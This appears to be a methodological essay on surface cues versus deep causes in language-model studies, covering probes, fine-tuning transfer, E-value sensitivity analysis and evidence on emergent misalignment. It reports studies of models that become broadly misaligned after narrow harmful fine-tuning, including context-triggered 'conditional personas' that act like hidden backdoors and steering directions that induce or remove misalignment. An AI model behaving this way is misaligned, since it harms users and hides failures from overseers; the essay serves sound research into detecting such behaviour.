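In *Causal Tongue-Tie*, Ding and Zhang (2026) trained probes to recognise the direction of a causal effect. The training questions agreed with common sense, such as smoking causing lung cancer. The test questions described a fictional world where, for example, smoking prevents it. A probe that relied on the usual association between smoking and cancer should fail on these questions. In all eight models, the probes recovered the answer supported by the description at least 96.9% of the time, although the models' own yes-or-no answers were right only 35% to 52.5% of the time.

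The probes also passed a shuffled-label control, with selectivity between 0.30 and 0.36. In a small intervention on 30 pairs of questions, ablating the causal direction removed 96% of the difference between the model's outputs for a question and its reversed version. Ablating a random direction removed almost none of the difference, and ablating a direction built from questions with meaningless placeholder names removed 32%. However, changing the activations along the causal direction did not reliably change the model's answers.

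Another test used a separate dataset about invented entities, where knowledge of real causes doesn't help. The probes were right 84% to 91% of the time using layer 24, but only 51% to 61% using layer 16, which Ding and Zhang used in other experiments. They report both results, but the success would have been more convincing if they had chosen the layer in advance.

Nonsense names remove familiar associations but leave the question template unchanged, and the probes were less robust to changes in template. When Ding and Zhang fitted a direction to one template and tested it on others, accuracy averaged 67%. In one test that held out two kinds of question, the probe classified only 8.3% of the items correctly for one kind. They acknowledge that their original labels were partly confounded with question format. The results are therefore strong evidence against word association, but only weak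 evidence against dependence on the template.

### Transfer beyond matched words

In *Perturbation*, Rozner and Shain (2026) tested for shared representations without a probe or a direction. They fine-tuned a model on a single wrong example and measured how its responses to other examples changed. If the model uses the same internal representation for two examples, damaging it by training on one should also affect the other.

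One experiment compared two uses of the ending "-er", as in "taller" and "teacher". The researchers taught trained and untrained versions of RoBERTa-large to drop the ending from one word, then checked whether the change spread to others. In the untrained network, it spread only between words that shared a token, regardless of how they used the ending. In the trained network, it spread mainly between words of the same grammatical type, and hardly at all between types, even when the words shared a token. Transfer separated the two types with an AUROC of 0.89 in the trained network and 0.52 in the untrained one. The method therefore passed both the untrained-network test and a direct test for shared tokens.

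A second experiment included a stricter lexical control. In "I know who the man liked", the object of "liked" is missing because "who" has taken its place. Linguists call this a *filler-gap* construction, and English has several kinds. Rozner and Shain trained the model Pythia 1.4B to put a word such as "him" in the gap, then looked for similar errors in other filler-gap constructions. For comparison, they measured the same target words in nearly identical sentences without a gap. The target words differed from those in the training example, so the model could not succeed by repeating the words it had been trained to produce.

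This test was run on versions of Pythia saved during training. After 512 training steps, errors spread about equally to sentences with and without a gap, and mostly followed similarities in the target words. By about 2,000 steps, they spread more to sentences with a gap, and the difference then grew. The extra spread cannot come from the target words, which were the same in both comparisons. This is good evidence that a model can first generalize by surface similarity and later acquire a more abstract representation that also guides its generalization.

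The experiments covered grammar in fairly small models, so they do not show that harmful intent or a persona works the same way. But researchers could adapt the design by fine-tuning a model on one harmful answer about knocking out a guard, then comparing how far the change spreads to the night-watchman prompt, which shares its intent, and to the wall prompt, which shares its words.

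## E-values and the strength of an unmeasured surface cue

A result can pass its falsification tests and still be due to a surface cue that nobody thought to test. Researchers can't adjust for a cue they haven't identified, but they can calculate how strong it would have to be to produce the whole result. They then have to judge whether a cue that strong is plausible.

### Cornfield's inequality

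In the 1950s, studies found far more lung cancer among smokers than among non-smokers. The statistician Ronald Fisher suggested that smoking might be harmless and that a genetic factor might predispose people to both smoking and cancer. Jerome Cornfield and colleagues replied in 1959 that if smokers have nine times the risk of lung cancer and a hidden factor is entirely responsible, that factor must be at least nine times as common among smokers as among non-smokers, as Xiang, Zhang and Feng (2026) explain in *Using large language models for sensitivity analysis in causal inference*. Nobody had found such a factor. Leppälä (2023), in *Sensitivity Analysis on Odds Ratios*, credits the argument with defeating Fisher's hypothesis.

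A little algebra shows why it works. Suppose that a share $p_1$ of smokers and a share $p_0$ of non-smokers have the factor, that it multiplies the risk of cancer by $b$, and that smoking does nothing. The ratio of smokers' risk to non-smokers' risk is then

$$RR=\frac{1+(b-1)p_1}{1+(b-1)p_0}$$

This ratio can't exceed $p_1/p_0$, however large $b$ is. It also can't exceed $b$, and it equals $b$ only if every smoker has the factor and no non-smoker does.

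The same reasoning applies to a surface cue in a prompt when the exposure is how active a supposed misalignment direction is. If the exposure is instead the choice of training data, the format of a test prompt can't confound it, so the reasoning doesn't apply.

### The bound of Ding and VanderWeele

Cornfield's argument limits each ratio separately, as if the other could be infinite. Ding and VanderWeele (2015), in *Sensitivity Analysis Without Assumptions*, found the limit when both are finite. Let $a=p_1/p_0$ be the number of times more common the cue is in the exposed group. For given values of $a$ and $b$, the formula above is largest when every exposed prompt contains the cue, so that $p_1=1$ and $p_0=1/a$. Substituting these values gives

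$$\text{largest possible } RR=\frac{ab}{a+b-1}$$

This derivation covers a single cue that is either present or absent and has the same effect in both groups. Ding and VanderWeele prove that the limit also holds for several confounders with any number of levels. In the general case, $a$ is the largest ratio between the two groups' frequencies of any one level of the confounder, and $b$ is the largest ratio between the outcome rates of any two levels within one group.

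In one early study, smokers had 10.73 times the lung cancer risk of non-smokers. A gene that was 10.73 times as common among smokers and multiplied the risk by 10.73 would satisfy both of Cornfield's conditions. But the gene alone could produce a risk ratio of at most 5.63, so after accounting for it, smokers would still have at least 1.91 times the risk of non-smokers.

The phrase "without assumptions" in the title applies only to the inequality. A researcher must still assume values of $a$ and $b$ to conclude anything about a particular result. *Simple yet Sharp Sensitivity Analysis for Unmeasured Confounding* (2021) describes bounds by Arvid Sjölander that require no such assumed values, but they can never rule out that the exposure has no effect.

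### Deriving the E-value

The E-value reduces the bound to one number by supposing that the two ratios are equal. Setting $a=b=E$ and requiring the bound to match the observed ratio gives

$$\frac{E^2}{2E-1}=RR,\qquad E^2-2RR\cdot E+RR=0,\qquad E=RR+\sqrt{RR(RR-1)}$$

The E in "E-value" stands for "evidence", according to *Sensitivity Analysis for Unmeasured Confounding in Medical Product Development and Evaluation* (2023). The E-value for the smoking study is 20.95. If the observed ratio is below 1, the researcher must take its reciprocal before applying the formula. Xiang and colleagues print a version of the formula with $|RR-1|$ under the square root, which gives an E-value of 1 for a ratio of 0.5 instead of the correct 3.41.

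Now take an invented result for a language model. When a supposed misalignment direction is active, 20% of answers are misaligned, and when it is inactive, 2% are. The risk ratio is 10, so

$$E=10+\sqrt{10\times 9}\approx 19.5$$

A surface cue with both ratios equal to 19.5 could explain the whole result. So could a cue with one ratio below 19.5, if the other were high enough. For a given $b$ greater than $RR$, the smallest sufficient $a$ is

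$$a=\frac{RR\,(b-1)}{b-RR}$$

A confounder that exceeds the E-value on only one of its two ratios may still be too weak to explain the observed ratio. Ding and VanderWeele give the example of an observed ratio of 3, which has an E-value of 5.45. A confounder with ratios of 5.5 and 3.1 could produce a ratio of at most 2.24.

### Sampling error

The E-value of 19.5 is calculated as if the observed ratio were exact. To allow for sampling error, researchers apply the same formula to the confidence limit closest to 1. With 100 independent answers in each group, the 95% interval for the invented result runs from about 2.4 to 42, and the E-value for the lower limit is 4.2. With 500 in each group, the lower limit is 5.3 and its E-value is 10. If the interval includes 1, the E-value for the limit is 1, because no confounder is needed to explain the result.

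*Technical Considerations in the Use of the E-Value* (VanderWeele, Ding and Mathur, 2019) compares two imaginary studies that both find a ratio of 1.18. The first has an interval from 1.04 to 1.33, and the second has one from 1.12 to 1.24. The E-values for the lower limits are 1.24 and 1.49, though most readers would treat the two studies alike.

### Odds ratios and continuous scores

Logistic regression gives odds ratios instead of risk ratios. *Methodological Tutorial Series for Epidemiological Studies* recommends using the odds ratio directly in the E-value formula if the outcome occurs in fewer than 15% of cases, and taking its square root first if the outcome is more common. The square root works well for mid-range rates. For example, rates of 60% and 30% have an odds ratio of 3.5, whose square root is 1.87, close to the true risk ratio of 2.

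The recommended method works badly for the invented result, whose odds ratio is 12.25. If the two groups are the same size, 11% of all answers are misaligned, and the method gives an E-value of 24. If the direction were active on 80% of prompts, the overall rate would be 16%. The method would then use the square root of the odds ratio and give an E-value of 6.5, although neither group's rate had changed. Leppälä warns that such conversions can be problematic and derives bounds for odds ratios directly. A researcher who has the counts can avoid the problem by dividing one group's rate by the other's.

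Many studies of misalignment use a score instead of a yes-or-no outcome. For scores that can't be negative, such as harmfulness from 0 to 100, Ding and VanderWeele replace the risk ratio with the ratio of the two averages. For other scores, the usual approximation divides the difference between the averages by the standard deviation to get $d$, then uses $RR\approx e^{0.91d}$. A difference of half a standard deviation then has an E-value of about 2.5. This approximation is doubtful when most scores are zero and a few are very high, as often happens with harmfulness.

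The *robustness value*, which the tutorial credits to Cinelli and Hazlett, is an alternative to the E-value for linear regression. It is the share of the remaining variation in both exposure and outcome that a confounder would have to explain to remove the effect. In the tutorial's example, a link between low income and death had a robustness value of 7.6%, and a confounder three times as strong as sex would not have removed it. A study of prompts could similarly compare the strength of an unmeasured cue with that of length or answer format.

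The choice of which answers to count can matter more than any of these conversions. In the invented result, 80% of answers are *aligned* when the direction is active and 98% when it is inactive. The ratio of these rates is 1.225, which gives an E-value of 1.75, while counting misaligned answers in the same data gave 19.5.

Both numbers are correct. Suppose a cue is present in 43% of the active prompts and none of the inactive ones, and raises the rate of misaligned answers from 2% to 44%. This cue would explain the whole result. For misaligned answers, its $b$ is 22 and its $a$ is infinite. For aligned answers, both ratios are 1.75. Prompts without the cue are 1.75 times as common in the inactive group, and they are 1.75 times as likely to get an aligned answer (98% against 56%). An E-value therefore means little unless the researcher compares it with ratios for the same coding of the outcome.

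### Comparing the E-value with a measured format effect

An E-value of 19.5 is less reassuring for prompts than it would be in most of medicine, where few risk factors have ratios that high. In Dubiński and colleagues' experiments on conditional misalignment, a request to reply as a Python string raised one GPT-4o model's rate of misaligned answers from under 0.4% to 22.3%, a ratio above 55. The table uses $b=56$ to show how much such a cue could explain.

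| How many times more common the cue is when the direction is active | Largest risk ratio the cue could produce |
|---|---|
| 2 | 2.0 |
| 5 | 4.7 |
| 12 | 10.0 |
| 50 | 26.7 |
| No limit | 56 |

A cue only 12 times as common in the active group could explain the invented ratio of 10. The last row applies when format separates the groups completely, for instance when every active prompt is a code template and no inactive one is. The bound then equals $b$, so format could explain any observed ratio below 56.

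In *The impossible confounder*, by contrast, vaccinated people had 0.08 times the disease risk of unvaccinated people, which corresponds to an E-value of about 24.5. The confounders that could explain this were often ten times as common among the vaccinated and cut the risk of disease by 99%, which the paper describes as hardly plausible. Even allowing for very strong confounders, it estimates a 3.9% probability that one could explain the result. *A Bayesian Reinterpretation of Cornfield-Type Sensitivity Analysis* (2026) also proposes reporting the probability that confounding exceeds the threshold, rather than only the threshold. Such probabilities depend on the range of confounder strengths that the researcher considers possible beforehand. For prompts, that range would have to include cues that are present in all of one group and none of the other.

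Fixed cut-offs have the same problem. *Geotemporospatial and causal inferential epidemiological overview and survey of USA cannabis* calls E-values above 9 high and treats 1.25 as the threshold for a potentially causal effect. By that standard the invented result would be very secure. VanderWeele and Mathur (2020), in *Developing best-practice guidelines for the reporting of E-values*, note that the original papers never provided cut-offs, because whether an E-value is large depends on the exposure, the outcome and what the researchers have already adjusted for.

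### What the comparison leaves open

The calculation shows only that the Python cue could explain a ratio of 10. To produce the full ratio, the cue would have to be present in every active prompt and in about 8% of the inactive ones. If it were present in 12% of active prompts and 1% of inactive ones, it would still be 12 times as common in the active group but would produce a ratio of only 4.9. Porotsky (2026), in *Inverse Confounding Analysis*, criticises the E-value for being one-sided in this way. His alternative also uses the frequencies of the exposure, the confounder and the outcome, and calculates every adjusted risk ratio compatible with them.

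The value of 56 may also be a poor estimate of $b$, because $b$ should compare prompts on which the direction is equally active. Dubiński and colleagues compared prompts with and without the Python request, regardless of the model's activations. If the request activates a persona direction that then causes the misaligned answers, the request might make no further difference among prompts on which the direction is already active, and $b$ could be close to 1. Using 56 would then assume the surface explanation instead of testing it. An overall ratio can also understate $b$, which Porotsky notes is the larger of the ratios in the exposed and unexposed groups.

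A ratio measured in one model may not apply to another. In GPT-4.1, trained on the same mixture, the Python request multiplied the rate by at least about 15. With $b=15$, the cue would have to be 28 times as common in the active group to explain a ratio of 10. In the original GPT-4o experiment, coding cues little more than tripled a rate that was already 20%. By Cornfield's rule, those cues could not explain a ratio of 10, however unevenly they were distributed between the groups. Part of the difference between the models arises because no cue can multiply a rate of 20% by more than five.

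### A baseline of zero

Control conditions in this field often produce no misaligned answers, which makes the risk ratio undefined. Suppose 20 of 100 answers are misaligned when the direction is active and 0 of 100 when it is inactive. A common fix, adding half an answer to every count, gives a ratio of 41 and an E-value of 81. But 0 misaligned answers out of 100 is also compatible with a true rate of about 3%, which would make the ratio 6.7 and the E-value 12.8. The result depends so heavily on how the zero is handled that neither E-value deserves much weight.

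Even if the true rate were zero, the evidence would not be infinitely strong, because the inactive prompts may all lack the cue, which would violate positivity.

### E-values for answer order and popularity

Lehmann, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut*, calculated E-values for shortcuts that language models take. They asked ten models questions such as "Which river is longer, the Danube or the Nile?" and separately asked for the length of each river. Models often gave an answer that contradicted their own numbers. The researchers examined three surface cues:

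- *order*, whether the larger item came first in the question;
- *popularity*, whether the larger item was also the one whose Wikimedia pages people viewed more;
- *co-occurrence*, whether the larger item's name was more closely associated with words such as "longest" in a set of word embeddings.

They also recorded whether ranking the pair by the model's own numbers gave the right answer. They then selected questions so that all 16 combinations of these four features were equally common. The risk ratio for a cue was the model's accuracy when the cue favoured the right answer, divided by its accuracy when it didn't. For order, they used whichever direction gave a ratio above 1.

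Order had the largest effect of the three cues. In Qwen3-1.7B, its risk ratio was almost 2 and its E-value was 3.28. The E-values for popularity and co-occurrence were about 1.1 to 1.6, although the highest reported risk ratio for popularity, 1.25, gives an E-value of 1.8 by the formula.

The conclusion about order is secure because Lehmann and colleagues asked about every pair in both orders, so no hidden property of the rivers could be more common in one order than in the other. An effect of order with an E-value of 1.1 instead of 3.28 would have been just as free of confounding. The only gap in this design is that the researchers dropped unusable answers, which could have been more frequent in one order, but for Qwen3-1.7B these were just 0.4% of the data.

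Nobody can randomly assign popularity to a river, however. If the larger river is also more famous, the difference in length may tend to be greater, which could make the question easier. The low E-values mean that a fairly weak confounder of this kind would be enough to explain the effect of popularity. They aren't evidence that such a confounder exists, and the effect could still be real.

In larger models, having the right numbers had an E-value above 2. Lehmann and colleagues describe this as comparatively strong causal robustness, which seems too generous. An easy pair makes a model more likely both to rank its numbers correctly and to answer correctly, even if the model never uses the numbers. If accuracy were 50% on hard pairs and nearly 100% on easy ones, $b$ would be about 2. Easy pairs would then need to be only three times as common among questions with correct numbers as among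 the rest to explain a ratio of 1.5, roughly what the largest models showed.

Lehmann and colleagues also advise against comparing risk ratios between models, and the same applies to E-values. If a cue raises accuracy by 20 points, the risk ratio is 1.5 for a model that starts at 40% and 1.29 for one that starts at 70%. The E-values are 2.4 and 1.9, although the gain is the same.

### Many weak confounders

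Epidemiologists have argued about the E-value since soon after its introduction. Ioannidis, Tan and Blum objected in 2019 that a high E-value offers little assurance when dozens of unknown confounders may exist, because their combined effect could be large even if each is weak. Sjölander and Greenland (2022) discuss this objection in *Are E-values too optimistic or too pessimistic?*

Several surface cues can together explain a ratio that none of them could explain alone. Suppose that five cues each double the rate of misaligned answers and are each twice as common in the active group. A prompt with all five is $2^5=32$ times as likely to get a misaligned answer as a prompt with none, and such prompts are 32 times as common in the active group. With $a=b=32$, the bound is about 16, more than enough to explain a ratio of 10.

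VanderWeele and colleagues largely accept the point. In their example, age, income, health and country are all unmeasured, and someone old, poor and frail in a country at war could easily have five times the risk of death of someone young, rich and healthy in a safe one. But they argue that researchers who know of several strong confounders and have measured none should look for better data. VanderWeele and Mathur say the method is most helpful when there is a single known unmeasured confounder, or when researchers have already adjusted for all the confounders they know of. A transfer study that has not adjusted for length, vocabulary or answer format meets neither condition.

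Blum, Tan and Ioannidis (2020) reviewed how researchers use the E-value and found that few papers reporting one concluded that confounding threatened their results. As Sjölander and Greenland recount, the review covered 516 E-values in 87 papers. The median was 1.82 where researchers thought confounding unlikely to affect the result and 1.88 where they thought it likely, so the size of the E-value evidently had little to do with the conclusion.

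VanderWeele and Mathur reply that the alternative is often no assessment, since 52 of the 69 comparison papers in the review did not discuss unmeasured confounding. They recommend that researchers report the E-value for the confidence limit, name the confounders they are worried about, and compare the E-value with the ratios for the variables they measured. For prompts, that would mean listing the ratios for length, answer format and the most predictive words.

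### A transformation of the risk ratio

Greenland argued in 2020 that the E-value only transforms the observed risk ratio and contains no information about actual confounders. It can therefore be too pessimistic as well as too optimistic. Adjusting for strong measured confounders such as age and sex may also remove much of the bias from related unmeasured ones, but the formula does not account for this.

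VanderWeele and colleagues agree that the E-value adds no information. They defend it as a more useful scale, since few people could tell from a confidence limit of 1.12 that its E-value is nearly 1.5. They also stress that $a$ and $b$ refer to whatever confounding remains after adjustment. If a study has adjusted for education, occupation and home ownership, income may add little further confounding. Similarly, comparing only multiple-choice prompts would remove many differences in length and vocabulary, so we would need to judge the remaining cues by smaller ratios than the 56 above.

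This reply answers the charge of pessimism only if researchers can estimate the remaining ratios, and the E-value doesn't help them do that. Greenland is right about information, and his point matters more in studies of prompts than in studies of patients because the plausible range is much wider.

### Large parameters with little bias

Sjölander and Greenland tested the method on the records of 288,253 Swedish cancer patients. The exposure was anti-inflammatory painkiller use before diagnosis, and the outcome was a later psychiatric diagnosis. They treated the 14 measured confounders as the only ones, then pretended not to have measured some of them, so they could calculate the true bias and the true values of $a$ and $b$.

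The risk ratio was 1.24 with no adjustment and 1.15 with full adjustment, so the bias was only 7%. The E-value was 1.79. But the true values were $a=9.93$ and $b=261$, and by the formula, confounding that strong could have produced a ratio of 9.6. A researcher who knew both values would have concluded that confounding could easily explain the whole association. After adjustment for the five most influential confounders, the bias was below 1%, but the bound still could not exclude a true ratio of 0.70.

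The discrepancy arises because $a$ and $b$ compare the most extreme combinations of confounders, however rare those are. The five surface cues show the same thing. If each is present in 40% of active prompts and 20% of inactive ones, independently of the others, together they produce a ratio of

$$\left(\frac{1+0.4}{1+0.2}\right)^5\approx 2.2$$

which is far below the bound of 16. Sjölander and Greenland conclude that a large E-value can give false reassurance and a small one false alarm.

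VanderWeele and colleagues had already proposed a solution. Researchers seldom need to remove all bias, and adjusting for a coarse version of the confounders, such as five groups ordered by risk, often removes at least 90% of it. The ratios between such groups are much smaller than those between the rarest extremes. Sjölander and Greenland accept this in principle but doubt that anyone could guess the ratios for a hypothetical grouping of unmeasured variables.

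Prompts differ from patients in two ways that bear on this dispute. The first makes confounding worse, because a template puts all its cues in the same prompt, so extreme combinations need not be rare. Suppose every active prompt used a template with all five cues, while one in 32 inactive prompts used it and the other inactive prompts had none of the cues. The cues would then produce the full ratio of 16.

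The other difference helps, because language model researchers usually still have every prompt, while epidemiologists running a cohort study can't go back and measure something they failed to record. The researchers could train a simple classifier on words, length and format to predict misaligned answers, divide the prompts into five groups by its score, and measure $a$ and $b$ for those groups directly. Sjölander and Greenland do support using the E-value as a quick check on whether a single known confounder needs further analysis. For a surface cue that someone can name, this analysis may take little more than counting the prompts that contain it and comparing answers with and without it.

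## Emergent misalignment as a disputed case

Researchers agree that fine-tuning a model on narrow harmful data can make it misbehave on unrelated subjects, but Domingues and colleagues say the reason is disputed. Several groups think this training activates a general persona or direction. Li and colleagues argue that misbehaviour spreads to prompts that resemble the training data, while Dubiński and colleagues argue that models learn personas tied to particular contexts.

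### A general persona or direction

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) compares a language model to an author who can write many characters. Training on huge amounts of text teaches the model these characters. Later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant, whose lines the user reads. To predict what a training example will do, Marks and colleagues ask, "What sort of character would say y in response to x?" Someone who puts security holes in code unasked is more likely than most to be malicious, so training on such code makes the Assistant more malicious in general. Marks and colleagues say they are unsure how complete this account is.

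Wang and colleagues at OpenAI explain the same idea in terms of training error. A malicious persona makes the bad answers in the fine-tuning data more probable, so strengthening it reduces the error but also makes the persona's other behaviour more likely. They also produced emergent misalignment by reinforcement learning, where the model receives only a score for each answer and has no bad examples to copy. They suggest that a score is enough because the model already represents misalignment. Some of these models mentioned a "bad boy persona" in their written reasoning.

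Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) argue in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* that models learn broad misalignment more easily than a narrow form, such as giving bad advice only about medicine. According to Dubiński and colleagues, Soligo's team found separate linear representations for broad and narrow misalignment, and fine-tuning led to the broad one by default.

In *Persona Vectors* (2025), Chen, Arditi and colleagues computed directions for traits such as "evil" by comparing a model's activations under system prompts that asked for opposite traits. Marks and colleagues stress that activations shift along the same directions whether a trait comes from a prompt or from training. But Chen and colleagues also reported that the directions predicted behaviour mostly by distinguishing types of prompt, and that the correlations shrank when they controlled for prompt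 type. Prompt format could therefore account for part of that evidence.

### Resemblance to the training data

Li and colleagues regard emergent misalignment as ordinary generalization that researchers can predict from the training data. Their main evidence is that, after fine-tuning, models give more harmful answers to prompts that were closer to the training data in the original model's activations. They deny that a single direction controls misalignment for every dataset, though not that a direction can control it in a particular model. They also object to describing the change as the model acquiring an evil persona. Their position is broader than the surface explanation, because similar activations can reflect similar meaning as well as similar form.

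Surface features also complicate one of the results supporting the persona account. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found that about 120 examples of secure code were enough to realign a model trained on insecure code, which looks like a switch between personas the model already had. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports similarly fast realignment, but traces most of it to differences in the length of the training answers. When the researchers evened out the lengths without changing the meaning, models could again go through repeated cycles of misalignment and realignment. Nobody has shown that length explains Wang and colleagues' result, but the same check would be easy to run there.

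### Personas tied to context

Dubiński and colleagues think that fine-tuning reduces training error both by shifting the model's behaviour in general and by teaching behaviour that depends on features of the prompt, such as a code template. Adding harmless data suppresses the general shift but can leave in place the prompt-dependent behaviour, which they call a conditional persona.

An independent researcher tested this idea by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-14B on bad medical advice, with irrelevant facts as system prompts, such as a sentence about mosquitoes in Iceland. The model gave misaligned answers 0.4% of the time without a system prompt and 22.6% of the time with one of the training prompts. Restoring the prompt also moved the model's activations part of the way back towards those of an openly misaligned model, so the irrelevant sentence apparently triggered an internal state as well as the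 misaligned answers.

The switch may be a matter of degree. Wang and colleagues found that the toxic-persona feature became more active on ordinary test questions when only 5% of the training data was bad, even though the model gave no misaligned answers. Dubiński and colleagues found that a similar share of insecure code was enough for a coding prompt to trigger misalignment. The two teams used different mixtures, but training may strengthen the persona on all prompts, and the cue may then push it past the threshold for misaligned answers.

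### Evidence for a shared direction

Soligo, Turner and colleagues reported the best-known evidence in *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They computed a direction for each fine-tuned model in the usual way, as the difference between its average activations on misaligned and aligned answers. The directions from models trained on bad medical, financial and sporting advice had cosines above 0.8 with one another in all but four layers. Adding such a direction to the original model's activations made it misaligned.

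Mohammed Suhail B Nadaf gives the ablation results in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*. Removing the direction at every layer reduced one model's misaligned answers from 17% to 0.25%, and removing it at a single layer reduced them to 4%. Removing the same direction eliminated 90% and 78% of the misalignment in models trained on other data with other settings. This is strong evidence of a common cause within that group of models. But all of them were versions of one original model, and all three datasets consisted of people asking for advice. Soligo and colleagues themselves warned that the success of one direction does not rule out a more complex representation.

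Haseeb and Tahir found overlap in the models' components too. Three of the five attention heads that contributed most to misalignment were the same in all three of their models. Transplanting the output of these heads from one model to another restored between 59% and 119% of their original effect on the model's preference for misaligned answers. Their models also learned from advice data. Haseeb and Tahir computed every direction from the same answers, all written by the medical model, so some of the similarity could come from those answers.

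Wang and colleagues found the toxic persona active in their insecure-code model as well as their advice models, although the insecure-code model had the most distinctive overall pattern of features. When they ranked features by how much their activity rose on the fine-tuning data alone, the toxic persona and three sarcasm features were among the top 100 of 2.1 million. This suggests that the training and test inputs share these features, which a ranking based only on test questions could not show. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) produced up to 62% misaligned answers by steering single features in four open models. Steering misaligned models the other way returned them almost to normal.

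Most of these directions come from models that were already misaligned, so they cannot show that the representation existed beforehand. Nadaf therefore extracted his from Qwen2.5-14B before any harmful fine-tuning. The model read the same answers under two system prompts, one describing the speaker as reckless and the other as cautious. The difference in activations could not come from the wording of the answers, although the wording of the prompts may have contributed. For each of four subjects, including code, he kept the four main directions of difference. The sets for different subjects overlapped far more than random sets would, and about 82% of what they shared lay outside a similar set of directions for style.

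| Intervention on the persona directions | Effect on misaligned answers | Effect with random directions |
|---|---|---|
| Remove them throughout fine-tuning | 27.7% to 0.0% | 27.7% to 27.5% |
| Remove them after fine-tuning | 36% of the misalignment disappears | Almost none disappears |
| Add them to the original model | 0.0% to 45.4% | No misalignment |

The first row is weaker evidence than it looks, because the model also stopped giving the bad answers it was trained to give. If the intervention prevented the model from learning to give those answers, there was nothing to transfer. The second row avoids this problem, and there the directions accounted for only about a third of the misalignment.

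### Tests outside the advice datasets

Li and colleagues extracted directions from models trained on data in other formats. The table gives the average cosine across layers.

| Model | Training datasets compared | Cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo | Medical advice and financial advice | +0.77 |
| Olmo | Medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 |
| Olmo | Financial advice and insecure code | +0.18 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and unpopular aesthetic preferences | +0.80 |
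| Qwen | Medical advice and the same advice recast as code | +0.46 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and aesthetic preferences recast as code | −0.12 |

The Qwen results are more informative. Bad medical advice and a taste for out-of-tune recorder music have little in common except a conversational format, yet their directions are very similar. Rewriting the same medical advice as code reduces the cosine to 0.46, so format clearly has a large influence on the direction. But 0.46 is still well above what random directions would give in a space of thousands of dimensions, so part of the direction seems to remain when the format changes.

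A cosine alone cannot show what two directions share. Suppose that each direction is the sum of a misalignment part $m$ and a surface part $s$, such as a blunt tone, with the two kinds of part at right angles. Then

$$\cos(d_1,d_2)=\frac{m_1\cdot m_2+s_1\cdot s_2}{\lVert d_1\rVert\,\lVert d_2\rVert}$$

If the misalignment parts are unrelated and have length 1, but both directions share the same surface part of length 2, the cosine is 4/5, or 0.8. If the misalignment parts are identical and the surface parts are opposite, all with length 1, the cosine is 0. A value above 0.8 could therefore come mostly from style, and a value near 0 could hide a shared cause. To tell these cases apart, researchers could compute every direction from answers matched for length, tone and format.

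Li and colleagues then tried an ablation across datasets. They removed directions from the Olmo model trained on bad medical advice and counted its misaligned answers.

| Direction removed | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| None | 4.48% |
| The medical model's own | 1.30% |
| The insecure-code model's | 15.28% |

This result rules out the strongest version of the shared-direction claim, that a direction from any misaligned model will reduce misalignment in any other. It is weaker evidence that the two models have nothing in common. Li and colleagues don't report a comparison with a random direction, so damage to the model's safety training could explain some of the increase.

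The increase might even reflect a shared effect. Suppose that, in the medical model, aligned and misaligned answers both have a value of about −5 along the insecure-code direction, and moving up this direction makes either model more harmful. Setting that value to zero would raise every answer by about 5 and increase misalignment. Steering the medical model both ways along the insecure-code direction would test this. If moving down reduced misalignment and moving up increased it, the direction would have a similar effect in both models despite the cosine of −0.04.

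### Models told to be evil

Li and colleagues also compared the trained models with the original models given only a prompt, which either told them to be evil or showed them eight examples of evil answers. They reasoned that if emergent misalignment were a general evil persona, all these models should show the same pattern. The table gives the correlation between harmfulness and distance from the insecure-code training data.

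| Model | Trained on insecure code | Told to be evil | Shown eight evil answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | −0.856 | −0.079 | +0.228 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | −0.644 | −0.280 | −0.005 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | −0.645 | −0.663 | +0.773 |
| Gemma-3-27B | −0.836 | +0.693 | +0.720 |
| Average harm score (0–100) | 27.7 | 49.9 | 17.5 |

They conclude that only the trained models have a strong negative correlation. That is true of the averages, but the correlations for models told to be evil range from −0.66 to +0.69, with an average of −0.08. Olmo had almost the same correlation when told to be evil as after training on insecure code. The prompted model had not been trained on that data, so its correlation must have another cause, perhaps that prompts closer to the data give a model more opportunity to do harm. The same cause could explain some of the trained model's correlation.

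The comparison also uses the wrong distance for the prompted models. Neither account gives a reason why distance from insecure code should matter to a model that never trained on it. For the models shown eight evil answers, the natural measure is distance from those answers. If harm also declined with that distance, prompting and training would look much more alike.

The system prompt, which calls for evil in every answer, also had a stronger effect than training, with an average harm score almost twice as high. If training only partly activated a persona, the persona might appear mainly on user prompts that encourage it. Researchers could try milder system prompts until the average scores matched, then compare the patterns again.

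Supporters of the persona account cannot dismiss prompted personas altogether, because they use prompts to extract persona vectors. Nadaf's results suggest that a prompted persona only partly reproduces a trained one. Directions found by prompting could induce misalignment, but removing them from a trained model left about two thirds of its misalignment.

"Evil" may also be the wrong persona to compare. Marks and colleagues list malice as one of several traits, including sarcasm, that bad training answers could suggest. A better comparison would train a model directly on a persona. *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) did this with answers from an evil character, which caused much stronger and more consistent misalignment than incorrect advice did. However, the incorrect advice in that study caused almost no misalignment, unlike the advice datasets in most other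 work, so the study does not show what a persona adds to data that already causes misalignment.

### The argument from format

Some of these results invite the argument that transfer depends on format, so no deep cause exists. Li and colleagues make a more limited claim, but it is worth setting out the strong version:

1. Changing the format of the training data or the test prompts changes the rate of misalignment, even when the content stays the same.
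2. A deep cause would produce transfer whatever the format.
3. Therefore no deep cause is at work.
4. Therefore surface similarity explains the transfer.

The first premise is well supported. Changing the format of the training data reduced misalignment by about half on average, although the rewriting itself may have contributed to the reduction. Coding cues also greatly increase misalignment in some models. But the misalignment that remains after a change of format still needs an explanation.

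The second premise is where the argument fails. It is true of a cause that is always active and always visible in the answers, but a persona need not be either. Suppose that every harmful answer comes from a persona, and that the model answers harmfully 60% of the time when the persona is active. If conversational prompts activate it half the time and code prompts a tenth of the time, the rates of harm are

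$$0.5\times 0.6=30\%,\qquad 0.1\times 0.6=6\%$$

Format changes the rate of harmful answers fivefold, but no harmful answer occurs without the persona. Format could also leave the persona equally active and change only how much opportunity an answer has to be harmful.

The third step follows if "deep cause" means something that works in every format, but the model could still have a persona that depends on context. The fourth step needs its own evidence because a cue can work through meaning, as the type of request may have done in Askin and colleagues' experiments.

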